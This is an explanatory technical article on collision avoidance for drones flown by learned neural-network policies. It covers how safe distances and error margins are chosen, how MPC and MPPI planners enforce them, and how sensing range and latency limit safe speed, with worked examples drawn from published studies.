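# Collision avoidance in learned drone navigation: how safe distances are set and enforced

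## Drones that learn to navigate, and what keeping a safe distance means

A quadrotor is a small aircraft that steers by varying the speeds of its four rotors. Collision avoidance is the part of its control that keeps it from hitting trees, walls and people on the way to a goal. A drone in an unfamiliar place has no map, so its onboard computer has to rely on current sensor readings. It also has to react quickly, because a drone flying at 5 m/s travels half a metre in a tenth of a second.

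Many fast research drones now navigate using a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into flight commands. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, by trial and error or by imitation, until the formula gives good outputs in practice flights, usually in simulation. Drones with such networks have flown through forests and collapsed buildings at speeds that earlier systems could not reach. But training alone does not guarantee that a drone will stay any particular distance from an obstacle. Engineers have to choose that distance and find ways to enforce it.

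### From camera to motors

*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone whose control cycle is a good example to follow, because later designs mostly vary its parts. The cycle starts with a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. A stereo camera computes one 30 times a second by comparing the views from its two lenses. Meanwhile, a second camera unit combines its images with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, velocity and tilt 200 times a second.

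The network takes in the depth image and the drone's velocity, tilt and desired direction of flight. About 25 times a second, it outputs three candidate paths for the next second, each with an estimate of its collision risk. Ordinary software smooths these into curves that the drone can physically follow and picks one with low risk. A tracking controller then calculates, 100 times a second, the total thrust and rotation rates needed to keep the drone on the curve. The flight controller converts these into commands for each motor 2,000 times a second.

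The lowest level of the control chain has to be fast because a quadrotor can produce thrust only along the axis of its rotors. It must tilt before it can brake or swerve, and holding a tilt takes constant correction. Information about obstacles arrives far more slowly. At 5 m/s, the drone travels about 20 cm between network outputs.

Some newer policies handle more of the control steps themselves. The network in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) outputs thrust and rotation rates directly, without producing a path or using a tracking controller.

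### Three ways to train a policy

Loquercio and colleagues trained a network in simulation to imitate an expert program. The expert had a complete three-dimensional map, perfect knowledge of the drone's motion and unlimited computing time, none of which a real drone has. It sampled 50,000 candidate paths, discarded those that hit something and kept the best three. The network learned to reproduce these from only the depth image and the drone's own motion. The researchers also let the partly trained network fly and had the expert supply correct paths from wherever it ended up, so that the training data covered the network's own mistakes. Imitation is limited by the quality of the expert, however, and at 10 m/s even this expert often failed to find a path.

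Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy controls a simulated drone and receives a numerical reward, which is higher for progress and lower for collisions. Training makes the commands that scored well more likely. The training program estimates from a sample of flights which way to change each weight. This estimate is noisy, so the method usually needs many flights.

The third way computes the change instead of estimating it. If every equation in the simulator is differentiable, the chain rule connects the drone's distance from a tree back through its position, acceleration and command to the weights. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with a very crude simulator that treated the drone as a point mass and the obstacles as planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders. The method needed a tenth of the samples that conventional reinforcement learning took to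 reach its best reward, and the resulting policy flew through real forest at up to 20 m/s.

In *APG-Planner*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on the same objective, one with simulator gradients and the other with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested each network in 50 simulated flights at each of two tree densities. The gradient-trained network reached the goal without collision in 94% of flights through sparse forest and 92% through dense forest. The PPO network did so in 60% and 64%, and flew more slowly. Both had the same training budget, which for the gradient method meant about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The result is therefore stronger evidence about efficiency than about what reinforcement learning could achieve with more time.

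### Why the map went

Before 2021, the usual design split the work into stages: sensing the surroundings, building a map, planning a path through it, and following the path. Engineers can develop and inspect each stage separately, but the stages run one after another, so their delays add up.

Loquercio and colleagues compared the processing time of their network with that of FastPlanner, an established map-based planner, on a desktop processor. FastPlanner took 65 milliseconds to turn a depth image into a plan, including 49 for mapping, while the network took 10. The actual gap was wider because a single depth reading may be noise, so FastPlanner needed two or three sightings of an obstacle before adding it to its map. In real woods and snowy terrain, the learned policy had no crashes at average speeds of 3 and 5 m/s. It completed eight of ten runs at 7 m/s and 60% at 10 m/s. Comparable map-based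 systems had averaged at most 2.29 m/s in similar surroundings.

The same pattern appeared in later tests. Li and colleagues flew EGO-Planner, another modular planner, through their densest large simulated forest 25 times at each commanded speed. It completed all 25 runs at 3 m/s, 12 at 6 m/s, 4 at 9 m/s and none at 12 m/s. Their own policy completed 23 of its 25 runs at 12 m/s.

APG-Planner is a current example of this approach. Its network reads a depth image of only 40 by 64 pixels and outputs nine numbers that give the position, velocity and acceleration the drone should have one second later. A fixed formula computes the curve from the drone's present state to that one. The drone flies the first tenth of a second of the curve, and then the network runs again. The whole calculation takes about 13 milliseconds on the drone's computer. Lee and colleagues flew the drone through real forests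 at a peak speed of about 11 m/s.

### Planning with a model: MPC and MPPI

Model predictive control (MPC) calculates a drone's commands in flight. It uses a model of the drone, a set of equations that predict where a given command will take the drone, to plan its flight over a short period ahead, called the horizon. The drone flies the first part of the plan, and then the controller plans again.

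In a simple example, a drone moves forward one metre per step and can shift one metre left, hold its line or shift one metre right as it does so. A pole stands on its line two metres ahead. With a horizon of three steps, the drone has 27 possible plans. A plan gets one penalty point for each metre the drone is off its original line at the end of each step, and any plan that hits the pole is forbidden. "Hold, left, right" takes the drone round the pole and back to the line with one penalty point, and no permitted plan has fewer. The drone carries out only the first "hold" and then plans again. If the next depth image shows another pole just to the left of the first, the new plan goes right.

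A real drone has too many possible plans to list. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) introduced a method, known as MPPI, that samples them instead. The controller draws many random command sequences, simulates each one with the model and gives it a cost S. It then averages the sequences, with weights proportional to exp(−S/λ), where the constant λ sets how steeply weight falls as cost rises. For example, if λ = 1 and the controller averages two of the toy plans, "hold, left, right" with a cost of 1 and "left, hold, right" with a cost of 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The blended path is 0.27 m left of the line after the first step, 1 m left at the pole, and back on the line at the end.

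Blending sequences can also cause a collision. "Hold, right, left" scores the same as its mirror image, "hold, left, right", but the average of the two runs straight into the pole. In *OA-MPPI*, Palladino, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw. Their controller simulates 500 sequences over a three-second horizon and checks the averaged path for collisions before flying it. If the check fails, the drone hovers at the last predicted state that the controller had verified as safe.

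*Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (Pochobradský, Procházka and colleagues, 2025) describes an MPPI planner that checks simulated paths directly against the latest depth image, with no map and no training. In simulation it avoided obstacles better than the learned controllers it was compared with, and in real flight it avoided them at up to 10 m/s. Much of the speed that learned policies gained may therefore have come from dropping the map. Learning and planning can also be combined, as the tracking controller on the 2021 drone was a form of MPC, and engineers have since paired neural networks with MPC in other ways.

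### Four distances and an example drone

An example makes the distances easier to compare. The quadrotor below is illustrative and corresponds to no particular product.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Collision radius | 0.3 m |
| Speed | 5 m/s |
| Greatest braking | 6 m/s² |
| Sensing range (the greatest distance at which it detects an obstacle reliably) | 6 m |
| Latency (the time from an obstacle becoming visible to the drone beginning to respond) | 0.1 s |

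These values are typical of research drones. The stereo camera in *PILOT* (2026), a study of a planner trained by imitation, has a range of about 7 m. Loquercio and colleagues put the worst-case camera delay at 66 milliseconds in their simulated tests, and processing on their real drone took another 42 milliseconds, for a total of about a tenth of a second. Braking at 6 m/s² in level flight requires a backward tilt of about 31 degrees, ignoring air drag.

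Seen from above as it hovers beside a tree trunk, this drone fits just inside a circle of radius 0.3 m around its centre, propellers included. In three dimensions the circle is a sphere, and its radius is the collision radius. Calculations use the sphere instead of the drone's real shape because a sphere looks the same from every side, so the drone's tilt doesn't affect them.

A second, larger circle marks the safe distance, the smallest permitted distance from the drone's centre to an obstacle's surface, here 0.5 m. The 0.2 m ring between the circles is the margin, which allows for errors in sensing, position and control. The clearance is the gap between the drone's body and the tree. If the bark is 0.8 m from the drone's centre, the clearance is 0.5 m. Clearance changes during flight, while the other three distances stay as the engineers set them. Safe distance is measured from the drone's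 centre and clearance from its body, so when the centre is 0.5 m from the bark, the clearance is only 0.2 m.

Many planners track these quantities with a signed distance field, a map that stores the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface, with a minus sign inside obstacles. If d is the field's value at the drone's centre, the clearance is d − 0.3 m, so the drone touches something when d falls to 0.3 m. The rule in the picture is d ≥ 0.5 m. Because d grows fastest straight away from the nearest surface, a planner can also use the field to push a path in that direction. Computing the field in flight was part of the mapping work that took up three quarters of FastPlanner's time. A simulator has the exact shape of every obstacle and can provide the same distances during training, so a policy can learn from them and later fly without them.

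### Rules, penalties and the missing guarantee

A controller can apply a rule such as d ≥ 0.5 m as a hard or soft constraint. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted plan or command must meet. A soft constraint adds a penalty to plans that break it, but such a plan can still be chosen if its other penalties are low enough. The toy plan used a hard constraint, because plans that hit the pole were ruled out. If hitting the pole instead added a penalty of half a point, flying straight through it would be the best plan, since going round adds a whole point. A penalty of fifty points would make the detour the best plan again, but the controller could still choose to hit the pole if avoiding it added more than fifty points.

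Palladino and colleagues note that MPPI on its own has only soft constraints, which is why they added the separate check. Training a policy usually involves soft constraints too. In APG-Planner, a penalty applies when the planned path comes within 1 m of an obstacle, and training weighs it against progress and smoothness. A trained policy is even further from enforcing a rule than MPPI is, because MPPI recalculates its penalties on every cycle, while the policy's penalty applies only during training. Unless engineers add a check, nothing on board compares the network's command with a permitted distance.

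Learned navigation still relies on new scenes resembling the training scenes closely enough. Loquercio and colleagues trained their method in 850 simulated environments and recorded no failures at up to 5 m/s in a test forest with 0.04 trees per square metre. When Li and colleagues ran the same method in different simulated forests, at the same density and a commanded 3 m/s, it completed 9 of 25 runs. Some of that drop may come from the test set-up, which sent images from one simulator to a drone in another, but the perfect result in the first forest still did not carry over to the others.

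A good real-world record can mislead in the same way. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) completed 20 outdoor flights, 589 m in all, without a collision. In 1,350 simulated trials across 11 varied settings, their policy reached the goal 86% of the time, and the failures included collisions as well as timeouts. *PILOT* presents its indoor flight as a sign of feasibility in the tested setting, not as a formal guarantee. To enforce a distance rule during flight, engineers have to add a mechanism such as a safety filter, which changes a policy's command as little as possible to make it meet a safety condition.

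## Choosing the safe distance

The example drone has a 0.2 m margin added to its 0.3 m collision radius. This margin has to cover every error that could put the drone closer to a tree than its computer calculates. Engineers find the margin by estimating each error and combining the estimates, and the result depends a good deal on how they combine them. The drone needs further distance to react and brake, and that distance depends on its speed.

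### Adding up the errors

Three errors matter for most drones. Path-tracking error is the gap between the path the drone plans and the path it flies, for example when a gust pushes it sideways. Position-estimate error builds up from small mistakes as the drone works out its own position from cameras and motion sensors. Obstacle-position error comes from noise in the depth readings and from obstacles that move after the drone measures them.

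Map resolution adds a rounding error. Many maps divide space into small cubes, called voxels, and record only which cubes contain a surface. If the cubes are 0.1 m wide, a piece of bark can be up to 8.7 cm from the centre of its cube. A planner that measures distance to the centre has to allow for this error, while one that treats the whole cube as solid already does.

Suppose that tracking error, position-estimate error and obstacle-position error (with the map's rounding included) can each reach 0.1 m. In the worst case, all three bring the drone closer to the tree at once, and the safe distance has to be

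0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 m.

Independent errors rarely peak together in the same direction. The usual way to combine them is to take the root of the sum of their squares:

0.3 + √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.47 m.

The collision radius stays outside the square root because the drone's body always takes up space. The example drone's safe distance of 0.5 m is therefore large enough to cover the second sum but not the first.

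Adding worst cases makes sense when the drone must stay clear under every combination of errors and engineers know a true limit for each. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) does this to prove that a planned path is collision-free for as long as the plan lasts. The method enlarges each moving obstacle by the distance it could travel, by an error allowance (0.3 m in their real flights) and by the drone's half-width. The plan then only has to keep the drone's centre outside the enlarged shape. In flights among moving obstacles, they assumed a top obstacle speed of 0.6 m/s, which adds 0.3 m after half a second and 1.2 m after two seconds. They enlarge the obstacle separately for each part of the plan to avoid using the largest figure everywhere.

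The proof fails if the limits are wrong. For example, a sensor usually detects only one side of an obstacle, so the drone may underestimate the size of a long object viewed end-on. Kondo and colleagues use a single allowance to cover errors in tracking and in the obstacle's position and size, so a large error of one kind leaves less room for the others. They also count the drone's body only once. If one program enlarged the obstacles by 0.3 m and another then kept the drone's whole body outside them, rather than just its centre, the 0.6 m in the example would become 0.9 m.

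How often the total error exceeds the root sum of squares depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they are independent. Suppose each error follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and 0.1 m is three times its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size. If the errors are independent, their total exceeds 0.17 m in the direction of the tree about 0.1% of the time. If one gust causes all three, so that they rise and fall together, the figure is about 4%. It is also about 4% if the errors are independent but equally likely to take any value up to 0.1 m in either direction. Errors can also share a cause when fast flight worsens tracking and blurs camera images at the same time. It is safer to add errors with a common cause directly and to use the root sum of squares only for independent errors.

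### When position drift matters

A drone can avoid a tree in front of it without estimating its own position in the forest, because its camera measures the tree's position relative to the drone. Error builds up only as the drone moves and keeps relying on that earlier measurement.

*Localization matters too* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this drift limits speed. In the paper's model, the drone's position estimate drifts sideways by a fixed amount, typically 1 cm, for each metre the drone flies after first seeing an obstacle. Over the example drone's 6 m sensing range, that comes to 6 cm. The obstacle grows wider in the drone's map as the drone approaches, so the drone has to swerve harder late in the manoeuvre and passes the obstacle with more sideways speed, which it must lose before it reaches the next one.

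Drift in the drone's position estimate matters mainly where obstacles are close together. In the model, a small drift did not change the highest safe speed when obstacles were 3.5 m apart, but lowered it when they were closer together. Drift had no effect with a single pillar in open space. The most accurate position estimate did not always allow the highest speed, because the model assumes, using rough numbers, that greater accuracy takes more computing time.

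Zhang and colleagues checked the model only in simulation, where they gave the planner the obstacles' positions directly instead of depth images. The model's predictions were within 20% of the highest speeds that worked, up to 18 m/s. Drift on a real drone can be smaller than Zhang and colleagues assumed. Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025), in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, cite two piloted forest flights that used the same laser scanner and positioning software as theirs. The final position was off by 0.19 m after 150 m and by 0.08 m after 420 m. If the error had built up evenly, it would have been less than 1 cm over 6 m, but it could have been larger earlier in the flight than at the end.

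A learned policy that reacts only to the latest depth image avoids most of this error because each image gives a fresh measurement. But it gets no measurement of an obstacle that has left the camera's view.

### Starting from an accepted risk

Engineers can also choose an acceptable risk and calculate the margin from it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the total error in the direction of the obstacle. A Gaussian error exceeds 3.1σ in that direction 0.1% of the time, so a margin of 3.1σ limits the risk to 0.1% if the obstacle's surface is roughly flat. In the example, each error has a standard deviation of a third of 0.1 m. The combined σ is 0.0577 m, which gives a margin of 0.18 m and a safe distance of 0.48 m.

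*SwarmCCO* (2020), a method for keeping quadrotors in a swarm apart, uses the same idea to turn a required probability into an ordinary constraint that a planner can handle. *Quadcopter Trajectory Time Minimization and Robust Collision Avoidance via Optimal Time Allocation* (2023) applies it to speed. For each position along the braking stretch, it calculates the highest speed that keeps the probability of collision below a chosen threshold.

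The 0.1% applies to a single moment at the safe distance, not to a whole flight. A drone that passes 100 trees at exactly this distance, with an independent error each time, has nearly a 10% chance of touching at least one.

The Gaussian assumption is also open to question. *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) defends it by arguing that Gaussian distributions suit many applications and that drones widely use the extended Kalman filter, a program that combines sensor readings into a Gaussian estimate. But the filter's popularity is weak evidence that the errors are Gaussian. A depth camera that misses a thin branch makes a very large error, and such errors may be more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Their frequency is also hard to measure, because an event with a probability of 0.1% occurs only about ten times in 10,000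 independent measurements.

A distributionally robust margin holds for a whole set of possible error distributions. *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2025) uses Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean and standard deviation σ of the error, not the shape of its distribution. For an accepted risk p, the margin is σ multiplied by √((1 − p)/p). The table applies both rules to the example drone.

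| Accepted risk | Gaussian margin | Safe distance | Cantelli margin | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 0.39 m | 4.36σ | 0.55 m |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.43 m | 9.95σ | 0.87 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.48 m | 31.6σ | 2.12 m |

At a risk of 0.1%, the margin is ten times as large when nothing is known about the shape of the error distribution, because Cantelli's inequality must hold even when the error is nearly always small but very occasionally enormous.

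When the drone has several obstacles in view, Mandaokar and Rinner divide a total permitted risk among them, giving the largest shares to the nearest and fastest-approaching ones. A larger share means a smaller margin. For example, a 4% share gives a margin of 4.90σ, and a 1% share gives 9.95σ. This method puts the largest margins around distant obstacles, where they restrict the drone least, but it gives the smallest margin to the obstacle that the drone is most likely to hit.

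### How much does extra clearance explain?

*DR²-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) starts from predictions of where moving obstacles will be and allows for those predictions to be wrong by a limited amount. This approach falls between trusting a predicted distribution completely and assuming nothing about its shape.

Their controller, a version of MPPI, uses ten predicted positions of each obstacle to calculate how far the drone would fall short of the required clearance on each simulated path. It then averages the worst 5% of outcomes (the conditional value-at-risk), which with ten predictions is the worst of the ten. Finally, it adds a correction for prediction error. If the predicted positions may be wrong by an average distance of ε, then in the worst case all of that error falls on the worst 5% of outcomes and moves them by ε/0.05, or 20ε. The correction therefore has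 the same effect as requiring 20ε of extra clearance.

The researchers tested this in a simulation of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, which they modelled as a sphere with a radius of 4 cm. It flew a figure of eight among two other Crazyflies. The controller received new predictions only every 0.3 seconds, while the other drones kept changing speed, so the predictions were often wrong. They chose ε = 1.5 mm in preliminary runs, which makes the extra clearance 3 cm, and then flew each controller 100 times. They gave the same 3 cm of clearance to an existing risk-aware version of MPPI, which uses conditional value-at-risk without the correction.

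| Controller | Required clearance | Runs with a collision | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MPPI | none set | 100 of 100 | no successful runs |
| Risk-aware MPPI | 0 cm | 47 of 100 | 1,301 |
| Risk-aware MPPI | 3 cm | 2 of 100 | 2,044 |
| DR²-MPPI without the correction | 0 cm | 37 of 100 | 1,410 |
| DR²-MPPI | 3 cm (from the correction) | 1 of 100 | 1,721 |

Extra clearance explains nearly all of the gain in safety. Adding it to the existing controller, with no other change, cut collisions from 47 to 2, and the difference between two collisions and one is too small to mean anything. DR²-MPPI did fly the course better, with a 16% lower cost at the same clearance. That advantage probably comes from the way it adds up risk along a path, since the correction only sets the clearance.

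A second simulation, with a ground vehicle at a roundabout, supports this interpretation. Without extra clearance, the risk-aware controller collided in 52 of 100 runs and DR²-MPPI in 67. With an effective clearance of 1.88 m, neither collided, and DR²-MPPI again had the lower cost.

The method could still be useful for calculating how much clearance each obstacle needs from measured prediction errors. The experiments did not test this use, because Beklaryan and colleagues chose a single value of ε by trial and applied it to all obstacles. They do not claim a safety guarantee. The required clearance is a soft constraint, and the drones violated it. In the Crazyflie simulation, both controllers were set to 3 cm, but the average closest approach was 1.3 cm for the risk-aware controller and 1.0 cm for DR²-MPPI.

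Real Crazyflies needed far more room than simulated drones, partly because the other drone sometimes wobbled in the air disturbed by the controlled drone passing above it. With an extra clearance of 17 cm, DR²-MPPI had no collisions in five flights, compared with three in five flights without the correction. The researchers did not fly the older risk-aware controller with the same 17 cm, so the real flights don't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the extra clearance.

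### Distances in published systems

Published safe distances are hard to compare because researchers measure them from different points. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses 0.45 m in simulation, and Kondo and colleagues use the same figure in real flights. The simulation study adds 0.45 m to a body radius of 0.25 m, so the drone's centre stays 0.70 m from the obstacle. For Kondo and colleagues, 0.45 m is the radius of the drone itself, and their settings for flights among static obstacles list no separate error allowance.

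Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SIGN*, measure the safe distance from the depth camera. Their indoor drone searches for the place shown in a photograph, and a safety program corrects its commands when the predicted collision risk is too high. They chose 0.9 m to suit the drone's top speed of 0.25 m/s. At that speed the drone takes 3.6 seconds to cover 0.9 m, compared with 0.18 seconds for the example drone, so the distance includes time to react as well as an allowance for error.

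Leprich, Rosenfelder and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Collision-Avoidance Constraints for Ellipsoidal Obstacles in Optimal Control*, used no margin. They represented a Crazyflie drone and an obstacle as ellipsoids that could touch but not overlap. An external camera system tracked the drone up to 240 times a second, far more precisely than a drone in a forest can track itself. Small disturbances and estimation errors still made the ellipsoids overlap slightly and briefly. To prevent this, the researchers suggest enlarging the obstacle's ellipsoid or tightening the constraint.

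The table converts the main figures to the same measure, the distance from the drone's centre to the obstacle's surface.

| Source | Published distance | Measured from | Distance from centre | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.9 m | camera | 0.9 m plus the camera's offset | depends on drone size |
| *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* | 0.45 m | body | 0.70 m | 0.45 m |
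| Kondo and colleagues, static obstacles | 0.45 m | centre | 0.45 m | none listed |
| Karhunen and colleagues | 0.4 m | centre | 0.4 m | about 0.13 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.37 m | centre | 0.37 m | none |
| Beklaryan and colleagues, real flights | 0.17 m | body | 0.21 m | 0.17 m |
| Leprich and colleagues | 0 m | body | 0.075 m horizontally | none |

The margin for Karhunen and colleagues' forest drone is an estimate based on the size of its frame and propellers, which reach about 0.27 m from its centre. Zhang and colleagues matched their distance to their drone's size so that the simulation would show exactly when the drone touched an obstacle.

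Some systems also include the obstacle's size in the safe distance. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) uses a combined radius of 0.8 m for a drone and a ball thrown at it, measured between their centres. A drone with a larger published safe distance may therefore fly closer to obstacles than one with a smaller figure.

### The cost of keeping too far away

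The worst-case sum is not always the best choice, because a larger safe distance keeps the drone out of narrow gaps. To fly between two trees, the drone needs a gap at least twice as wide as the safe distance. With a safe distance of 0.47 m, the example drone can fly through a 1 m gap. With 0.6 m, it needs a gap of 1.2 m, so it has to find another way round or stop.

Karhunen and colleagues flew in two forests, the denser of which had about 2,220 trees per hectare, or one per 4.5 m². In a regular grid, the trees would be about 2.1 m apart, and a safe distance of just over 1 m would close every gap. The 2.12 m in the Cantelli table would make the forest impassable. Real trees leave some wider gaps but also many narrower ones, and the spruces there had many low branches.

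Extra distance worsens performance even on successful flights. In the Crazyflie simulation, adding 3 cm of clearance raised the average cost of the older risk-aware controller's successful flights by 57%. It also prevented 45 collisions in 100 runs, which easily justified the increase. If the first few millimetres had prevented most of those collisions, the full 3 cm would be hard to justify. Engineers can find out how much clearance is needed only by testing several distances.

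A large distance can also leave the drone with no permitted path. If a planner blocks every place that a moving obstacle could reach, then the next time it plans, the blocked region may include the drone's position. Kondo and colleagues' planner therefore uses soft penalties to choose a rough route and applies the strict distances only when it calculates the detailed path.

A similar problem caused crashes in the forest tests. Karhunen and colleagues' route planner chose the shortest path, which often ran along the edge of the 0.4 m zone around a tree. A small tracking error then moved the drone's centre into the zone, although its body had not touched the tree. The MPC treated the edge as a hard constraint and could no longer find a solution, so the drone kept following old commands and hit the tree. Planning the route with a slightly larger distance than the controller enforces would leave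 room for such errors.

Worst-case distances can also rule out flights that would have succeeded. The radar study calculated how far away a drone must detect a ball to be sure of avoiding it, assuming that the ball comes straight at the drone's centre and the drone does not brake. In outdoor tests with the drone flying towards the ball, only 8 of 15 flights met this condition, yet the drone avoided the ball in all 15. These results show that the condition is cautious, but 15 flights are too few to show that it is unnecessary.

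Varying the safe distance by direction can reduce its drawbacks. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) criticises margins that are based on worst-case constants and are the same in every direction. Because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can swerve, it escapes fastest in the direction it already tilts. The method calculates what thrust the drone can reach within one control step, and from that how well it can escape in each direction.

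## Matching speed to what the sensors can see

The distance a drone needs to react and brake grows with its speed, so engineers can calculate its maximum safe speed from its sensor's range.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the drone is flying straight at a wall at speed v. Before it responds, it covers a distance of vL, where L is the latency. It then brakes at a steady rate b. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). When the drone stops, its centre must still be at least the safe distance d from the wall. All of this has to fit within the sensing range s:

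vL + v²/(2b) + d ≤ s

The worst-case sum of the example drone's errors gave a safe distance of 0.6 m. At 5 m/s, the drone therefore needs 0.5 + 2.08 + 0.6 = 3.18 m. Solving the rule for v gives the highest speed at which it can stop in time:

v = √(b²L² + 2b(s − d)) − bL

With a range of 6 m, the limit is about 7.5 m/s. At 3 m, it drops to 4.8 m/s, so 5 m/s is no longer safe. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, without a separate safe distance, to limit how fast a simulated air taxi descends.

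Weak braking lowers the example drone's speed limit more than slow reactions do. Doubling the latency to 0.2 s reduces the limit from 7.5 m/s to 6.9 m/s, while halving the braking rate reduces it to 5.4 m/s.

### Swerving instead of stopping

A drone can also fly round a narrow obstacle without slowing down. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case for a robot with limited acceleration among static obstacles. The robot is safe if it can react and move far enough sideways before it reaches the obstacle.

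The time this takes depends on whether the drone must stop moving sideways by the end. Let R be the combined radius, the smallest distance allowed between the centres of the drone and the obstacle, and let a be the sideways acceleration. A drone that accelerates all the way covers R in √(2R/a) seconds. If it has to stop, it accelerates over the first half of the distance and brakes over the second. Each half takes √(R/a), so the total is 2√(R/a), which is 41% longer.

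*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* uses the longer time in a speed limit that it takes from Falanga and colleagues:

v = s/(L + 2√(R/a))

Camera latency makes little difference to this speed limit on an ordinary drone. For a range of 2 m, a combined radius of 0.8 m and a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², the limit is 3.38 m/s with a single conventional camera (26 ms latency), according to the radar study. An event camera (7 ms latency), which reports brightness changes pixel by pixel instead of taking whole images, raises it only to 3.49 m/s. The difference grows when a drone can accelerate harder. DroneBelow (2019), an online news site, reported a gain of about 12% from event cameras for a drone whose thrust is 20 times its weight, but the drone that Loquercio and colleagues flew had a ratio of only 4.4.

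Loquercio and colleagues extended the analysis to include the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. They calculated this time as √(2φJ/T), where φ is the tilt angle, J is the drone's resistance to rotation and T is its greatest turning force. A steeper tilt gives more sideways acceleration but takes longer to reach, so they searched for the angle that allowed the highest speed. For a simulated drone avoiding a pole 1.5 m thick, first visible at 6 m, the best angle was 65.5 degrees. Tilting that far took 125 ms, and the highest speed was 13.5 m/s. Without the tilting time, the formula would give about 19 m/s.

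The formula is approximate. It ignores sideways movement during the tilt, which makes it cautious, but it assumes the drone can still be rotating when it reaches the chosen angle, which makes it optimistic. In simulation with perfect depth images, the learned policy avoided the pole every time at up to 7 m/s but in only 60% of runs at 10 m/s. The limit reflects only what is physically possible with the drone and its sensor, so a policy can fail well below it.

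Tilting also delays braking. If the example drone rotates as quickly as the simulated one, it takes about 86 ms to reach the 31-degree tilt it needs for full braking. Counting this delay as extra latency lowers its stopping limit from 7.5 to 7.0 m/s. The remaining examples leave out the delay to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The critical distance

To allow for thrown balls, the radar study replaces the drone's own speed with the closing speed, v_c, and calculates a critical distance between the two centres:

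critical distance = R + v_c × (L + √(2R/a))

If the drone starts responding farther away than this, it can move sideways by R before the distance along its path shrinks to R. It then has to hold that sideways position until the obstacle has passed.

Suppose the example drone is flying at a trunk 0.4 m thick. The combined radius is the trunk's radius plus the safe distance, or 0.8 m, as in the radar study. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², the movement takes 0.52 s. At 5 m/s, the critical distance is

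0.8 + 5 × (0.1 + 0.52) ≈ 3.9 m

from the centre of the trunk, or 3.7 m from the bark.

Without the first R in the formula, the drone would finish moving sideways only as it drew level with the trunk. Shortly before that, their centres would be 0.69 m apart instead of the required 0.8 m. Adding the whole of R is more than enough, since in this example an extra 0.22 m would keep the centres at least 0.8 m apart throughout.

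The formula's evasion time is correct only if the drone is still accelerating sideways when it has moved a distance R. The drone in the radar study speeds up over the first half of a dodge and slows down over the second, so the whole dodge must be at least 2R long. If the example drone had to finish a dodge of exactly 0.8 m, it would need 0.73 s, and the critical distance would rise to about 5 m.

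The table compares stopping with swerving for the same trunk, using the shorter evasion time. It measures range to the bark.

| Range at which the drone detects the trunk | Highest speed if it stops | Highest speed if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 7.5 m/s | 8.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 6.7 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| 4 m | 5.8 m/s | 5.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 4.8 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| 2 m | 3.5 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

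Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, so swerving needs less room than braking only above about 6.2 m/s. Swerving also requires free space beside the obstacle, which a wall or a dense row of trees may not leave.

Braking alone cannot avoid an obstacle that keeps coming. If an object as wide as the trunk flies towards the drone at 5 m/s while the drone also flies at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the critical distance is about 7 m, or 6.8 m from the object's surface. The drone cannot detect the object from that far away. To be sure of dodging it after first detecting it at 6 m, the drone would have to fly no faster than about 3.8 m/s.

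### Why a short trigger distance is too late

A simple avoidance program might start a dodge whenever an obstacle comes within a fixed distance, such as 2 m between centres. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the example drone has 0.24 s before the distance along its path shrinks to the combined radius. Latency takes 0.1 s of that, and in the remaining 0.14 s the drone moves about 6 cm sideways, but it needs to move 80 cm. At 10 m/s, it has 0.02 s left after latency and moves about a millimetre.

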